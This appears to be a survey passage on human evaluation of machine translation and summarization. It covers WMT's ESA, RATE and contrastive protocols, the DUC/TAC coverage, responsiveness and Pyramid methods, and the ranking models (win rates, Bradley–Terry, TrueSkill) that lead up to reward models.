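A median of 34 seconds is little time to compare a passage with its source, find the errors and choose a score. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had people judge part of the WMT 2024 English–Russian data again without time pressure, covering the human translation and the outputs of the seven top-rated systems. In-house evaluators with verified English used ESA, while 13 professional translators used a new protocol called RATE. RATE has ten main error categories, five levels of severity instead of two, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

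| Judges and protocol | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Groups of systems told apart by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's judges, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house evaluators, ESA | 2 min 28 s | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6 min 19 s | 4.66 | 7 |

The largest jump is between two groups that used the same protocol. Popov and colleagues concluded that the choice of judges may matter even more than the choice of protocol. However, their in-house evaluators also had extra examples of major and minor errors, and both new groups saw eight translations of each segment at once, while standard ESA shows one. The experiment cannot separate the effects of skill, time, instructions and side-by-side viewing.

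More marks do not necessarily mean better judgement either, because careful readers of the same Russian text disagreed about much of what was wrong with it. The RATE translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, which suggests that those were mostly real. But they found only 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators had marked, and the in-house evaluators found only 52% of the errors that the RATE translators had marked.

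The human translation's rank depended on the scoring method. By overall score, it came third with WMT's judges, third with the in-house evaluators and first with the RATE translators. When Popov and colleagues instead counted five points for each major error and one for each minor error, it came first, fourth and third respectively. In RATE's separate scores, the human translation was best for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1 for the best system, but third for accuracy, at 80.8 against 83.7. Whether machines have reached human parity in this data depends on how much weight a reader gives to fluency and accuracy. Popov and most of the co-authors work at Yandex, whose system was among the seven, though it did not come first on any of these measures.

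### Contrastive ESA

Six minutes per segment is too slow for an evaluation on WMT's scale. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried to save time without hurrying the judges. A judge who scores three translations of a document separately has to read the source three times. With contrastive ESA, the judge reads it once and sees the translations in parallel columns. Seeing an error in one column may also help the judge notice the same error in another. Song and colleagues had already tried side-by-side annotation in 2025, using MQM and two translations.

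Unlike relative ranking, contrastive ESA gives each translation its own marks and its own score out of 100. Scores go up in steps of 5, with written descriptions to explain them. A score of 85 or more means the translation conveys the full meaning in natural language and needs little or no proofreading. A score from 45 to 60 means the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision, and 20 or below means it needs retranslating. Judges can return to earlier screens and change their answers, which helps when they notice a type of error only after several documents.

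Zouhar and colleagues tested these changes separately. In a small experiment, judges saw one translation at a time under either the old ESA guidelines or the new ones. The average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4 with the new guidelines. Judges took longer with them, at 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, and the ranking of systems was no more stable.

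The main experiment varied the number of translations on screen. Professional translators used the new guidelines throughout to judge English–Japanese translations of 38 documents by nine systems and a human translator. Some translations appeared twice to measure how consistent each judge was.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two judges | Gap between one judge's two scores | Errors marked per segment | Stability of the ranking |
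|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.797 |

The gaps are mean absolute errors in points out of 100. Stability measures how well a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, where 1 is a perfect match.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing judges three translations on screen together. Compared with showing one, this cut the time per segment by 31% and the gap between judges by 3 points. The single-translation baseline also used the new guidelines, and the main experiment did not include the old form of ESA. With three translations, judges were 47% faster on news but no faster on social media posts.

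The evidence for better judgement is weaker. Individual judges were no more consistent with themselves when they saw three translations side by side, and the ranking was only slightly more stable. They also marked fewer errors per segment, although one argument for this format was that it would help them notice more. They may have become better at ignoring trivial faults, or they may have read each translation less closely, and we can't tell which from the number of errors marked.

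Judging translations together also lets each one's score depend on the others shown with it, which is the problem DA was meant to remove. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. With three on screen, the estimate was 0.6 or 1.4 points, depending on whether Zouhar and colleagues measured the strength of the others by their best score or their average. They consider the effect negligible because it is smaller than most differences between systems and because random grouping spreads it evenly. However, the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart.

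The number of translations on screen had a larger effect. All ten translators, human and machine, scored higher when judges saw three translations than when they saw one, by about 4 points on average. The human translator gained 5.8 points and rose from fifth place to third. The scores are therefore only partly absolute, and those from a three-column evaluation are not directly comparable with those from a single-column one. A shift of 4 points could also move some segments across a fixed threshold. In *Pterodactyl*, for example, Garland and Berger (2026) treat a segment as error-free if it scores at least 85 and has no marked errors, a definition similar to the one in a WMT 2026 subtask.

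### WMT 2026

WMT (2026) planned two large changes to its human evaluation. Judges would see several translations together, and people would evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones. In earlier years the organisers had used automatic scores to drop weak systems before people saw them. To make the extra work manageable, they planned dynamic sampling, in which judges see the weaker systems less often as results come in. Their findings paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

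The organisers used Pearmut, and Zouhar and Kocmi describe how dynamic sampling can work in it. Judges first score every system on a fixed number of items. The software then picks systems with probability inversely proportional to their current rank. With five systems, the leader gets about 44% of the next judgements and the last gets about 9%. Suppose B is better than C, but after five items C averages 50 and B averages 49. The software now picks C more often than B. If C's average was too high through luck, further scores will tend to lower it until B overtakes it. No system's probability falls to zero, so with enough judgements the order should be correct.

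With a limited budget, a system whose early scores were low by chance gets fewer opportunities to recover. Standard significance tests also assume that earlier scores did not influence which items people judged, so Zouhar and Kocmi advise researchers to correct for the sampling before they report results. Pearmut can put systems of similar quality on the same screen, which gives more information about how they compare but means that strong systems mostly appear beside other strong ones. Systems score slightly lower when they appear beside good ones, and this penalty would no longer be spread evenly, as it was with random grouping.

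In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) analysed WMT's released judgements. The release covers 48 systems, with 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors, 49% of them major. Their team had entered translations selected mainly by an automatic metric, MetricX, from the output of seven models. Across the 16 language pairs the team entered, translations that people had written from scratch had the highest average score, although human translations existed for only six of those pairs.

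The results support the decision to have people judge every system. MetricX scored TranslateGemma's output higher than that of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But judges gave the TranslateGemma translations that the team submitted an average of 54, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's and 81 for Gemini's. Other systems did about equally well on the documents where the team used open models and on those where it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so harder documents do not explain the difference.

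The final order also depends on how the scores are averaged. Averaged over segments, Kanojia and colleagues' entry scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 systems. When they averaged within each document first, it scored 67.4 and came 20th, while machine translations that people had corrected rose from 8th to 2nd. The ranks changed because of how WMT divided the texts. Judges scored a video transcript as one segment, while a document of software text could contain up to 37. For Kanojia and colleagues' entry, spoken texts made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents, and it did worst on them. The released data don't show which average is official. Since judges also scored different systems on different sets of texts, Kanojia and colleagues treat these ranks as descriptive, and compare systems only on segments or documents for which judges had scored both systems' translations.

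## How did the DUC and TAC evaluations judge summaries?

Unlike a translation, which should keep all of its source's meaning, a summary has to leave most of it out. People disagree about what to leave out, so judging a summary's content requires a standard for what belongs in it. NIST first used a single reference summary as that standard, and later judged summaries by how well they answered a question. Researchers at Columbia University tried combining several references.

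### One judge for each topic

*The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) describes the first rounds of DUC. In 2001, ten retired information analysts each chose six sets of about ten news articles and wrote reference summaries of them. They then judged the systems' summaries.

NIST still worked in much the same way in 2005, according to Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005*. For each topic, one of ten NIST assessors wrote a question and picked 25 to 50 articles that answered it. One question asked what American tobacco companies had done to expand overseas in the early 1990s. Systems had to answer in at most 250 words. A single assessor judged all the summaries on a topic. That assessor had usually written the question and had always written a summary for the topic. Writing a summary took about five hours.

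Under this arrangement, a strict judge lowers every system's score on a topic, so systems can still be compared fairly. But because nobody else judged the same summaries, the main results don't measure inter-annotator agreement, and NIST had to run separate studies to do so. Judges might also favour summaries that made the same choices as their own. *DUC 2005* (Dang, 2006) explains that judges saw all the summaries in random order without names. But their own was among them, and after five hours' work they could probably recognise it.

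### Coverage of a reference summary

From 2001 to 2004, judges measured content with a program called SEE (Summary Evaluation Environment), which showed a reference summary beside the summary being judged. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) describes the procedure. Software split the reference into units of about a clause each, and the summary being judged into sentences. For each unit, the judge marked every sentence that expressed at least some of the same facts, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning the marked sentences expressed together. The choices were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, except in 2001, when they were "none", "hardly any", "some", "most" and "all". The coverage score was the average over all the units. NIST had the judges work unit by unit because judges in earlier evaluations had found it harder to make one decision about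 a whole summary.

Judges also had trouble making these estimates consistently. Nenkova and Passonneau cite a 2002 study by Lin and Hovy in which judges gave the same answer as before in only 82% of cases. Even this figure may overstate their consistency, because it isn't corrected for chance agreement, which was probably high. Two summaries of the same articles often have little in common, so many units would have got the lowest mark.

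The score also depended on who had written the reference. Harman and Over describe two 50-word references for a set of articles on US military aircraft crashes. One says that such crashes are more common than people might think and that investigations always follow. The other lists crashes by year and type of aircraft. A system that listed crashes would do badly against the first and well against the second.

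Harman and Over measured how the choice of reference and the choice of judge affected the judgments. In 2001 one person judged the same summaries against two different references, in 2002 three people judged them against the same reference, and in 2003 four people each used a reference they had written themselves.

| Year | What varied | Sets of articles | Average gap between a summary's highest and lowest score | Correlation between systems' scores |
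|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Reference | 20 | 48% | 0.64 |
| 2002 | Judge | 6 | 48% | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| 2003 | Judge and reference | 30 | 69% | 0.79 to 0.90 |

The 2001 and 2002 figures are for 50-word summaries. Some of the larger gap in 2003 is expected, because the highest and lowest of four scores tend to be further apart than those of two or three.

Individual scores were therefore very unstable, but the order of the systems changed much less. Harman and Over concluded that rankings were reliable when NIST averaged over dozens of sets of articles and about ten judges, but that scores for a single set were not. They also checked whether particular judges favoured particular systems, since averaging over topics would not necessarily remove that effect. It was not statistically significant in the 2003 data (p = 0.29). Still, with a correlation of 0.64 between 12 systems' scores, many of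 the systems could change places.

Nenkova and Passonneau were less satisfied because they wanted to know which summaries were good, not only which systems were. In the 2003 results, some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. Developers also need to know how good individual summaries are when they try to find out why a system did badly on a topic.

### Readability and responsiveness

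DUC judged how well a summary read separately from what it contained. In 2005, judges answered five linguistic quality questions without looking at a reference or at the topic:

| Quality | What the judge looked for |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | No stray datelines or formatting, wrong capitals or "obviously ungrammatical sentences" that make the text hard to read |
| Non-redundancy | "No unnecessary repetition", whether of sentences, of facts or of a full name where "he" would do |
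| Referential clarity | "It should be easy to identify who or what" each pronoun or noun phrase refers to, and what part a person plays in the story |
| Focus | Every sentence has to do with the rest of the summary |
| Structure and coherence | Sentences build on one another, so that the summary is more than "a heap of related information" |

The marks were 1 (very poor), 2 (poor), 3 (barely acceptable), 4 (good) and 5 (very good). These labels are as short as those on WMT's adequacy and fluency scales, but the judges at least had a description of each quality they were marking.

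To judge content, NIST replaced coverage with responsiveness, which was how much of the information in a summary helped answer the topic's question. Judges no longer compared each summary with a reference. They gave marks from 1 to 5 and had to give each mark to at least one summary on every topic. A 5 therefore meant a summary was among the best on its topic, and NIST converted the marks to ranks before averaging them.

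To see whether the results depended on the judge, NIST had a second person score responsiveness on 20 of the 50 topics. The two sets of average scores had a rank correlation of 0.900 when the human summarizers were included, and 0.775 for the automatic systems alone. The second figure is more useful for choosing between systems, because the first is raised by the wide gap in quality between human and automatic summaries.

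Dang reports that the judges disliked the forced ranking. They found it hard to sort 36 or more summaries into five groups, and often felt that the summaries did not fall into that many. They asked for a more absolute scale, and in 2006 NIST let them mark responsiveness from "very poor" to "very good", as they did for the linguistic qualities. WMT's judges asked for the opposite change that same year, but they were comparing five translations of one sentence, while DUC's judges had to keep dozens of 250-word texts in mind. Dang accepted that the new scale might separate systems less well, but expected it to show more accurately how much the summaries differed.

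Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* describes how NIST also began to measure two kinds of responsiveness. Content responsiveness excluded readability as far as possible, while overall responsiveness included it. Judges gave the overall mark after finishing everything else, without access to their earlier marks, and NIST told them to go by their "gut" reaction. Many found it helpful to ask themselves how much they would pay for the summary.

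A simple baseline entered by NIST shows why it kept the measures apart. The baseline copied the opening of the most recent article, up to 250 words. Because a journalist had written this text, it scored 4.22 for structure and coherence, while the best competing system scored 3.28. But it came 34th of 35 for content responsiveness, because one article rarely answered the whole question. It came 28th for overall responsiveness.

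Dang then used linear regression to estimate how much each quality had counted in each judge's overall marks. The weights varied widely between judges. For one judge, content had a weight of 0.73 and structure and coherence had a weight of about zero (−0.05), while for another the weights were 0.20 and 0.53. The regressions explained between 39% and 75% of the variation in each judge's marks, so they describe only roughly how the judges decided. But they suggest that two judges could agree about every quality of a summary and still give it different overall marks.

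NIST did not collect overall marks in 2007. In a presentation for that year's meeting, *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, Dang (2007) estimated them from the 2006 data with a single set of weights: 0.65 for content, 0.20 for structure and coherence, and 0.15 for the other four qualities together. These weights average the different priorities of ten people and may not match those of any one person.

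### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau addressed the problem of relying on a single reference summary by using several, and they treated facts as more important if more of the summaries mentioned them. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) give a full account in *The Pyramid Method*.

Annotators first read several reference summaries of the same articles and look for information that the summaries share. They call each piece of information a content unit. A unit is at most a clause long, and its weight is the number of references that contain it. In one example, all six references mentioned that an executive named Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three mentioned that he moved in March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. Usually only a few units appear in every reference and many appear in just one, so a chart of the units by weight looks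 like a pyramid.

Statements can count as the same unit even if their wording differs. In *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues show a unit labelled as the Concorde crossing the Atlantic in under four hours. One of its sources gives the time as three and a half hours and another as less than four. Annotators have to decide whether such statements are close enough to count as one.

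Next, annotators look for these units in the summary they are judging and add up the weights of those they find. The original Pyramid score divides this total by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach:

score = (total weight of the summary's units) / (highest possible total for that number of units)

Suppose the references yield five units, with weights of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. A summary contains the units with weights 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. The best three units would give 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the summary scores 7/10, or 0.7. Many different summaries can get full marks if several units have equal weight. In this example, a two-unit summary scores 1 if it contains the unit of weight 4 and either unit of weight 3.

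The modified score changes only the number of units in the ideal summary, which becomes the average number in the references. The five weights above add up to 13, so if there were four references, they had 13/4 units each on average, or about three. The ideal total is then always 10, however many units the summary itself contains:

| Units in the summary | Total | Original score | Modified score |
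|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 4, 2 and 1 | 7 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Weights 4, 2 and 1, and one unit that no reference contains | 7 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Weight 4 only | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The original score measures how well a summary uses the units it has, so a single important fact is enough for full marks. The modified score measures how much of the important content the summary includes. It is also easier to compute, because annotators don't have to divide the remaining text into units, which they found hard to do reliably. In DUC 2005, the modified score separated systems better and correlated more closely with responsiveness. However, it doesn't penalize irrelevant or false sentences, except that they take up space in the summary.

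Nenkova and colleagues tested how many references a pyramid needs. They used three sets of articles with ten human summaries each, and treated the score from nine references as correct. With one reference, the same summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on which reference was used. When two summaries really differed, a single reference put them in the wrong order 8% of the time, and three references did so 1% of the time. Four references never did, but they still missed 17% of real differences. Nenkova and colleagues recommended using four or five. The test was small and used only summaries written by people, so the results might have been different for machine summaries.

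The method depends on annotators agreeing both when they build the pyramid and when they match a summary to it. To measure agreement on building, Nenkova and Passonneau compared their own two annotations of four summaries and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. They had invented the method, so other people might agree less. In DUC 2005, members of competing teams and other volunteers did the matching, without training and under time pressure. For six sets of articles, two people separately annotated the same machine summaries, and alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68.

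The pairs agreed more closely on final scores than on units, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.95 for the modified score. One reason is that annotators can find different units and still reach the same total, as when one finds two units of weight 2 and the other finds one of weight 4. A high correlation between scores is enough for ranking systems, but the lower agreement on units is more relevant to a developer who wants to know which facts a summary missed.

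In 2006, Passonneau and colleagues gave annotators clearer guidelines and practice examples, and had the participating teams check one another's work in pairs. The evaluation found many more significant differences between systems than the 2005 evaluation had, even though each pyramid used four reference summaries instead of seven. The researchers credited both the better procedure and better systems. Average scores ranged from 0.065 on the hardest topic to 0.357 on the easiest, so a fair comparison needs many topics.

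Even with all these measures, DUC could distinguish few of the systems from one another. In 2005, only eight of the 31 systems were significantly more responsive than the baseline that copied an article's opening. *DUC in context*, a survey of the evaluations from 2001 to 2006, found that throughout the coverage results, most human summaries were clearly better than most automatic ones, and most automatic ones did not differ significantly from one another.

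### Judges who saw the same summary twice

DUC became part of TAC in 2008. NIST's judges now gave each summary one mark for readability, in place of the five linguistic quality marks, and one for overall responsiveness. They also did the Pyramid annotation themselves. One person still handled each topic. Teams could enter two versions of a system, and these sometimes produced identical summaries, which provided an unplanned test of the judge's consistency. The judge saw the two copies among 40 to 50 other summaries, usually not in a row.

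Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) used these duplicates in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*. In 2011 there were about 60 pairs for each of seven judges. The following alphas compare each judge's two scores for the same text:

| Judgement | Least consistent judge | Average of seven judges | Most consistent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.519 | 0.73 | 0.867 |
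| Overall responsiveness | 0.490 | 0.76 | 0.931 |
| Pyramid score | 0.872 | 0.93 | 0.975 |

These figures measure how consistent each judge was with their own earlier scores, so they don't give a minimum for agreement between different judges. The averages for readability and responsiveness, 0.73 and 0.76, are too close to strongly support Owczarzak and colleagues' suggestion that readability is the vaguer quality. Consistency varied more between judges. The most consistent judge ranked first on all three measures, while others fell below 0.55 when they gave a single mark. Every judge was more consistent on Pyramid scores, partly because different content units can add up to the same total.

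Owczarzak and colleagues then removed all the topics that the least consistent judge had marked and ranked the systems again. The new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.978 with the old one on each measure. When they removed the topics marked by the two least consistent judges, the correlations were between 0.946 and 0.986. High correlations were likely because the rankings shared most of their data. They show that one or two inconsistent judges had not determined the ranking, but they do not show whether seven other people would have produced the same one.

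Inconsistent judges mattered more for the scores of individual summaries. Leaving out the least consistent judge raised the average correlation between ROUGE and a judge's Pyramid scores from 0.771 to 0.828, and between ROUGE and a judge's readability scores from 0.579 to 0.626. The team also trained an automatic metric, CLASSY, to predict human scores, with and without the topics scored by the least consistent judges. Removing these topics improved its predictions in most cases, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

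### Later expert and crowd studies

DUC's wording remained in use after the evaluations ended. For *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues had judges rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The definition of coherence came from DUC's question on structure, and that of fluency drew on its question on grammar. Relevance meant selecting important content. Consistency meant that the article supported what the summary stated, which none of DUC's five questions covered. Consistency was less of a concern at DUC because most of its systems copied sentences from the articles, whereas newer systems wrote their own and could make things up. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a summarizer on human comparisons in 2020, also had people rate separate qualities such as coherence and accuracy.

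Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary in *SummEval*. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed the summaries they had disagreed on most, and alpha rose to 0.71. They could see and discuss one another's scores in this second round, so 0.71 does not measure how much experts agree when they work alone.

Human judgements became more important when general language models began to write summaries. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries in direct comparisons with those of systems trained for the task, even though GPT-3's got much lower automatic scores. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes this result and the many collections of human judgements that researchers have built to test automatic metrics. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions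 about which metrics work because they built and used these collections in different ways.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) returned to counting facts in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They split each reference summary into atomic content units, each stating one simple fact. "The plane crashed near Paris in July", for example, contains a crash, a place and a date. Crowd workers then marked whether each unit appeared in a system's summary, and their agreement reached an alpha of about 0.76. Yes-or-no answers about single facts are easier to give consistently than SEE's percentages, and someone else had already decided what the facts were. The units all count equally, unlike those in a pyramid, because each article had only one reference.

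When Liu and colleagues instead asked people to rate summaries without giving them a reference, the ratings partly reflected preferences unrelated to the article. They warned that models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, may do well in such evaluations by appealing to these preferences. This is a plausible explanation for results like GPT-3's, but it is also plausible that the references were poor and people were right to prefer the model's summaries. Atomic content units cannot show which explanation is right because, like SEE, they measure how well a summary matches one reference. Automatic scores also depend on the references. On several datasets, including DUC 2004, ROUGE can rank the same models differently when the set of references changes.

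## How are comparisons turned into scores?

Each ranking covers only the few outputs that one judge saw together. To rank a dozen translation systems or train a reward model, researchers have to combine thousands of these rankings into scores.

### From one ranking to ten pairs

Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, give an invented example in which a judge ranks five translations of the French sentence "Il ne va pas". WMT would split this ranking into ten pairs, nine with a winner and one tie:

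| Translation | Rank | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does not go. | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| He goes not. | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| He did not go. | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| He go not. | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| He not go. | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The pairs don't record how much better one translation was than another. "He does not go" gets one win over "He goes not" and one over "He not go". The ranks didn't record this either, because WMT attached no meaning to the gaps between them.

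The ten pairs are also not independent. If one translation beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must beat the third. Ten separate judgements with three possible answers each could come out in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, but five translations can be ranked in only 541 ways, even with ties allowed. A judge who misreads one translation can get four pairs wrong. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, lists further links between the pairs: judges saw consecutive sentences from the same document, and they saw some items twice so that WMT could measure agreement.

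In *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) compared pairs selected one at a time with pairs taken from five-way rankings, each of which yields ten. They trained a model on part of the WMT 2013 data and used it to predict other judgements. The model predicted 47.9% of them correctly when trained on 400 pairs selected one at a time, 45.9% when trained on 400 pairs from only 40 rankings, and 49.2% when trained on all the pairs from 400 rankings. A ranking was therefore more useful than one separately selected pair but less useful than ten. With 6,400 pairs, it made no difference whether they were selected singly or taken from full rankings.

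In WMT's 2016 evaluation, Bojar and colleagues collected 32,499 rankings of five translations each, which would normally give 324,990 pairs. They ended up with 569,287 because systems often produced identical translations. The software showed judges each distinct translation only once and gave its rank to every system that had produced it. If two systems share one of the five translations, the ranking covers six systems and yields 15 pairs, including an automatic tie between those two. This method saved work, but the additional pairs contain no additional human judgements.

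### Win rates and their critics

WMT changed the rule for combining the pairs three times in ten years:

| Official rule in | A system's score |
|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | (wins + ties) / all its comparisons |
| 2012 | wins / (wins + losses) |
| 2013 | wins / (wins + losses) against each opponent, averaged over opponents |
| 2014–2016 | Average ability, estimated by TrueSkill |

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) objected in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that the original rule rewarded systems for being similar to others. Hopkins and May illustrate this with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie in the other third, so both score 2/3. If B's developers enter the same system again under another name, the two copies always tie, so B's score rises to 5/6, the average of 2/3 and 1, while A's stays at 2/3.

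Something like this may have affected the 2010 English–Czech results. CU-BOJAR, which used the popular translation software Moses, tied in about 20% of its comparisons. PC-TRANS, a commercial system built very differently, tied in about 13%. CU-BOJAR scored higher if ties counted as wins (65.6% against 62.1%), and PC-TRANS scored higher if they counted as losses (49.4% against 45.0%). When ties are left out, as Bojar and colleagues recommended, both score about 57%.

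A system's score also depended on its opponents. Up to 2011, WMT hid the reference translation among the systems as a check on the judges. The reference won or tied about 96% of its comparisons, so systems compared with it more often should have scored lower. Bojar and colleagues found this pattern for English–German (a correlation of −0.43) but the opposite for Spanish–English (0.34), and almost no correlation overall (−0.11). The formula creates this bias, but random pairing seems to have kept it small in most of the data.

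Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012), in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, describe another source of the same bias. In earlier years, judges were not allowed to rank their own team's system. If the team behind a very good system did a lot of judging, other systems were compared with it less often, and their scores rose slightly.

In 2012 the organisers stopped counting ties and removed the reference translations. Lopez pointed out that a system could still score lower because it was compared too often with the best machine systems. In one of his examples, system B always beats system C, but B wins only two of its five comparisons while C wins two of its four. B is compared with A, the best system, three times, and C only once.

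Lopez proposed looking at which system won each pairing and choosing the order that contradicts the fewest judgements. On 25 sets of WMT results from 2010 and 2011, this order violated 396 preferences in total, while three versions of the win rate violated between 979 and 1,215. The lower total was guaranteed, because his method minimises violations. More importantly, he found that over half of the sets contained cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so no ranking could agree with all three results.

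Callison-Burch and colleagues objected that Lopez's method ignores useful evidence. Suppose system A beats B in all 100 comparisons but beats C in only 60 out of 100, and B and C win 50 each against one another. The method can't separate B from C, although C did far better against A. It can also put too much weight on narrow wins. For English–German in 2012, it ranked RBMT-4 first because judges preferred it to ONLINE-B by 45% to 42%, a difference that was not significant. By win rate, RBMT-4 was third, well behind the top two.

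Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, tested the rules on 15 invented systems, each with a different known average quality. He simulated five-way rankings and counted how often each rule put two systems in the wrong order. With 10,000 pairwise comparisons, the 2012 win rate misordered 13.2% of system pairs and Lopez's method 17.6%. Expected wins, which WMT adopted in 2013, misordered 13.1%. This rule averages a system's win rates against each opponent, so a system is not penalized for facing a strong opponent more often than others do. Koehn's simulation chose opponents at random, so it could not show much of this advantage.

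### Fitting an ability to each system

Another approach is to assume that each system has an underlying ability and find the abilities that best explain the results. The idea comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that when people compare two things, their impression of each varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. If the impressions are normally distributed and independent, with averages μ and standard deviations s, then

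P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry studied a simpler model, in which each item has a positive strength π:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If each item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, this probability is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

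The following invented results show how a fitted model can disagree with a win rate:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A wins 60, B wins 40 |
| B and C | 200 | B wins 160, C wins 40 |
| A and C | 14 | A wins 12, C wins 2 |

B has the highest overall win rate, with 200 wins out of 300 (67%). A has 72 out of 114 (63%) and C has 42 out of 214 (20%). But A beat B and did better than B against C. B came first only because most of its comparisons were with C, the weakest system. The Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C strengths of 6, 4 and 1, which exactly match the win rates of A over B (6/10), B over C (4/5) and A over C (6/7).

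Expected wins also ranks A first here, with an average of 0.73 against 0.60 for B. If nobody had compared A with C, however, A and B would both have averaged 0.60. The Bradley–Terry strengths would still have been 6, 4 and 1, because the model adjusts for the strength of each system's opponents, and A's only opponent, B, usually beat C.

These models place each system at one point on a line, so they cannot reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A system that has won every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry score. The models also correct for how hard an opponent is to beat, but not for how a strong translation on the same screen can change a judge's opinion of the others.

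Hopkins and May complained that researchers kept inventing ranking rules with no way to choose between them. They suggested testing how well each method predicts held-out judgements. Their own model resembles Thurstone's. It adds random noise for differences between judges and predicts a tie when two translations seem close enough in quality. It predicted the 2010 and 2011 judgements better than simpler methods did. On the 2012 data, which no longer included reference translations as competitors, two methods based on win rates did about as well. A fitted model therefore seems to help most when one competitor is much better than the rest.

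Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed for rating players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill keeps an estimate μ of each system's ability and a variance s² that represents its uncertainty. When system 1 beats system 2, the estimates change as follows:

μ₁ increases by (s₁² / c) × v, and μ₂ decreases by (s₂² / c) × v

Here c increases with the uncertainty about both systems, and v is larger when the result is more surprising. Ignoring the allowance for ties, v is about 0.29 if the winner's estimated ability was higher than the loser's by c, and about 1.53 if it was lower by c. Such an upset therefore moves the estimates about five times as far as the expected win. The variances shrink as results come in, so later comparisons change the estimates less. TrueSkill can also select which systems to compare next, and it prioritises close matches because their results are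 harder to predict.

After training on 400 comparisons, TrueSkill predicted 47.9% of judgements correctly and expected wins predicted 46.5%. After 6,400, the figures were 49.5% and 48.7%. The best possible method of this kind would have reached only 52.5%, because these methods use the identities of the systems but not their output. TrueSkill also selected its own training comparisons, so not all of its advantage came from the model. By 2016 WMT had more than 10,000 pairwise comparisons for every language pair, and the choice between the two methods probably mattered less than the debate suggests.

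WMT also reported how certain each rank was, using a method from Koehn. In 2016 the organisers drew 1,000 random samples from the data with replacement, each as large as the original, and ran TrueSkill on each. They discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of each system's ranks, grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped, and treated each group as tied. This grouping can overstate how close two systems are. For Russian–English, AMU-UEDIN's range was 1–2 and UEDIN-NMT's was 4–5, but they were officially tied because the overlapping ranges of three other systems linked them.

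Koehn resampled pairwise comparisons as if they were independent, which could make the ranges too narrow. In his simulation, however, a system's true rank fell outside its range only 2.0% to 3.4% of the time, within the 5% he had allowed. He estimated that, with 15 systems, about 40,000 comparisons are needed to find significant differences between 70% of system pairs, and about 350,000 to reach 90%.

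### From systems to single answers

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to score individual answers, whereas WMT estimates one score for each system, so a competition with 12 systems produces 12 scores. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, even for answers that nobody has judged. Sakaguchi and colleagues noted that none of the ranking methods in their own work used the text of the translations, and reward models fill this gap.

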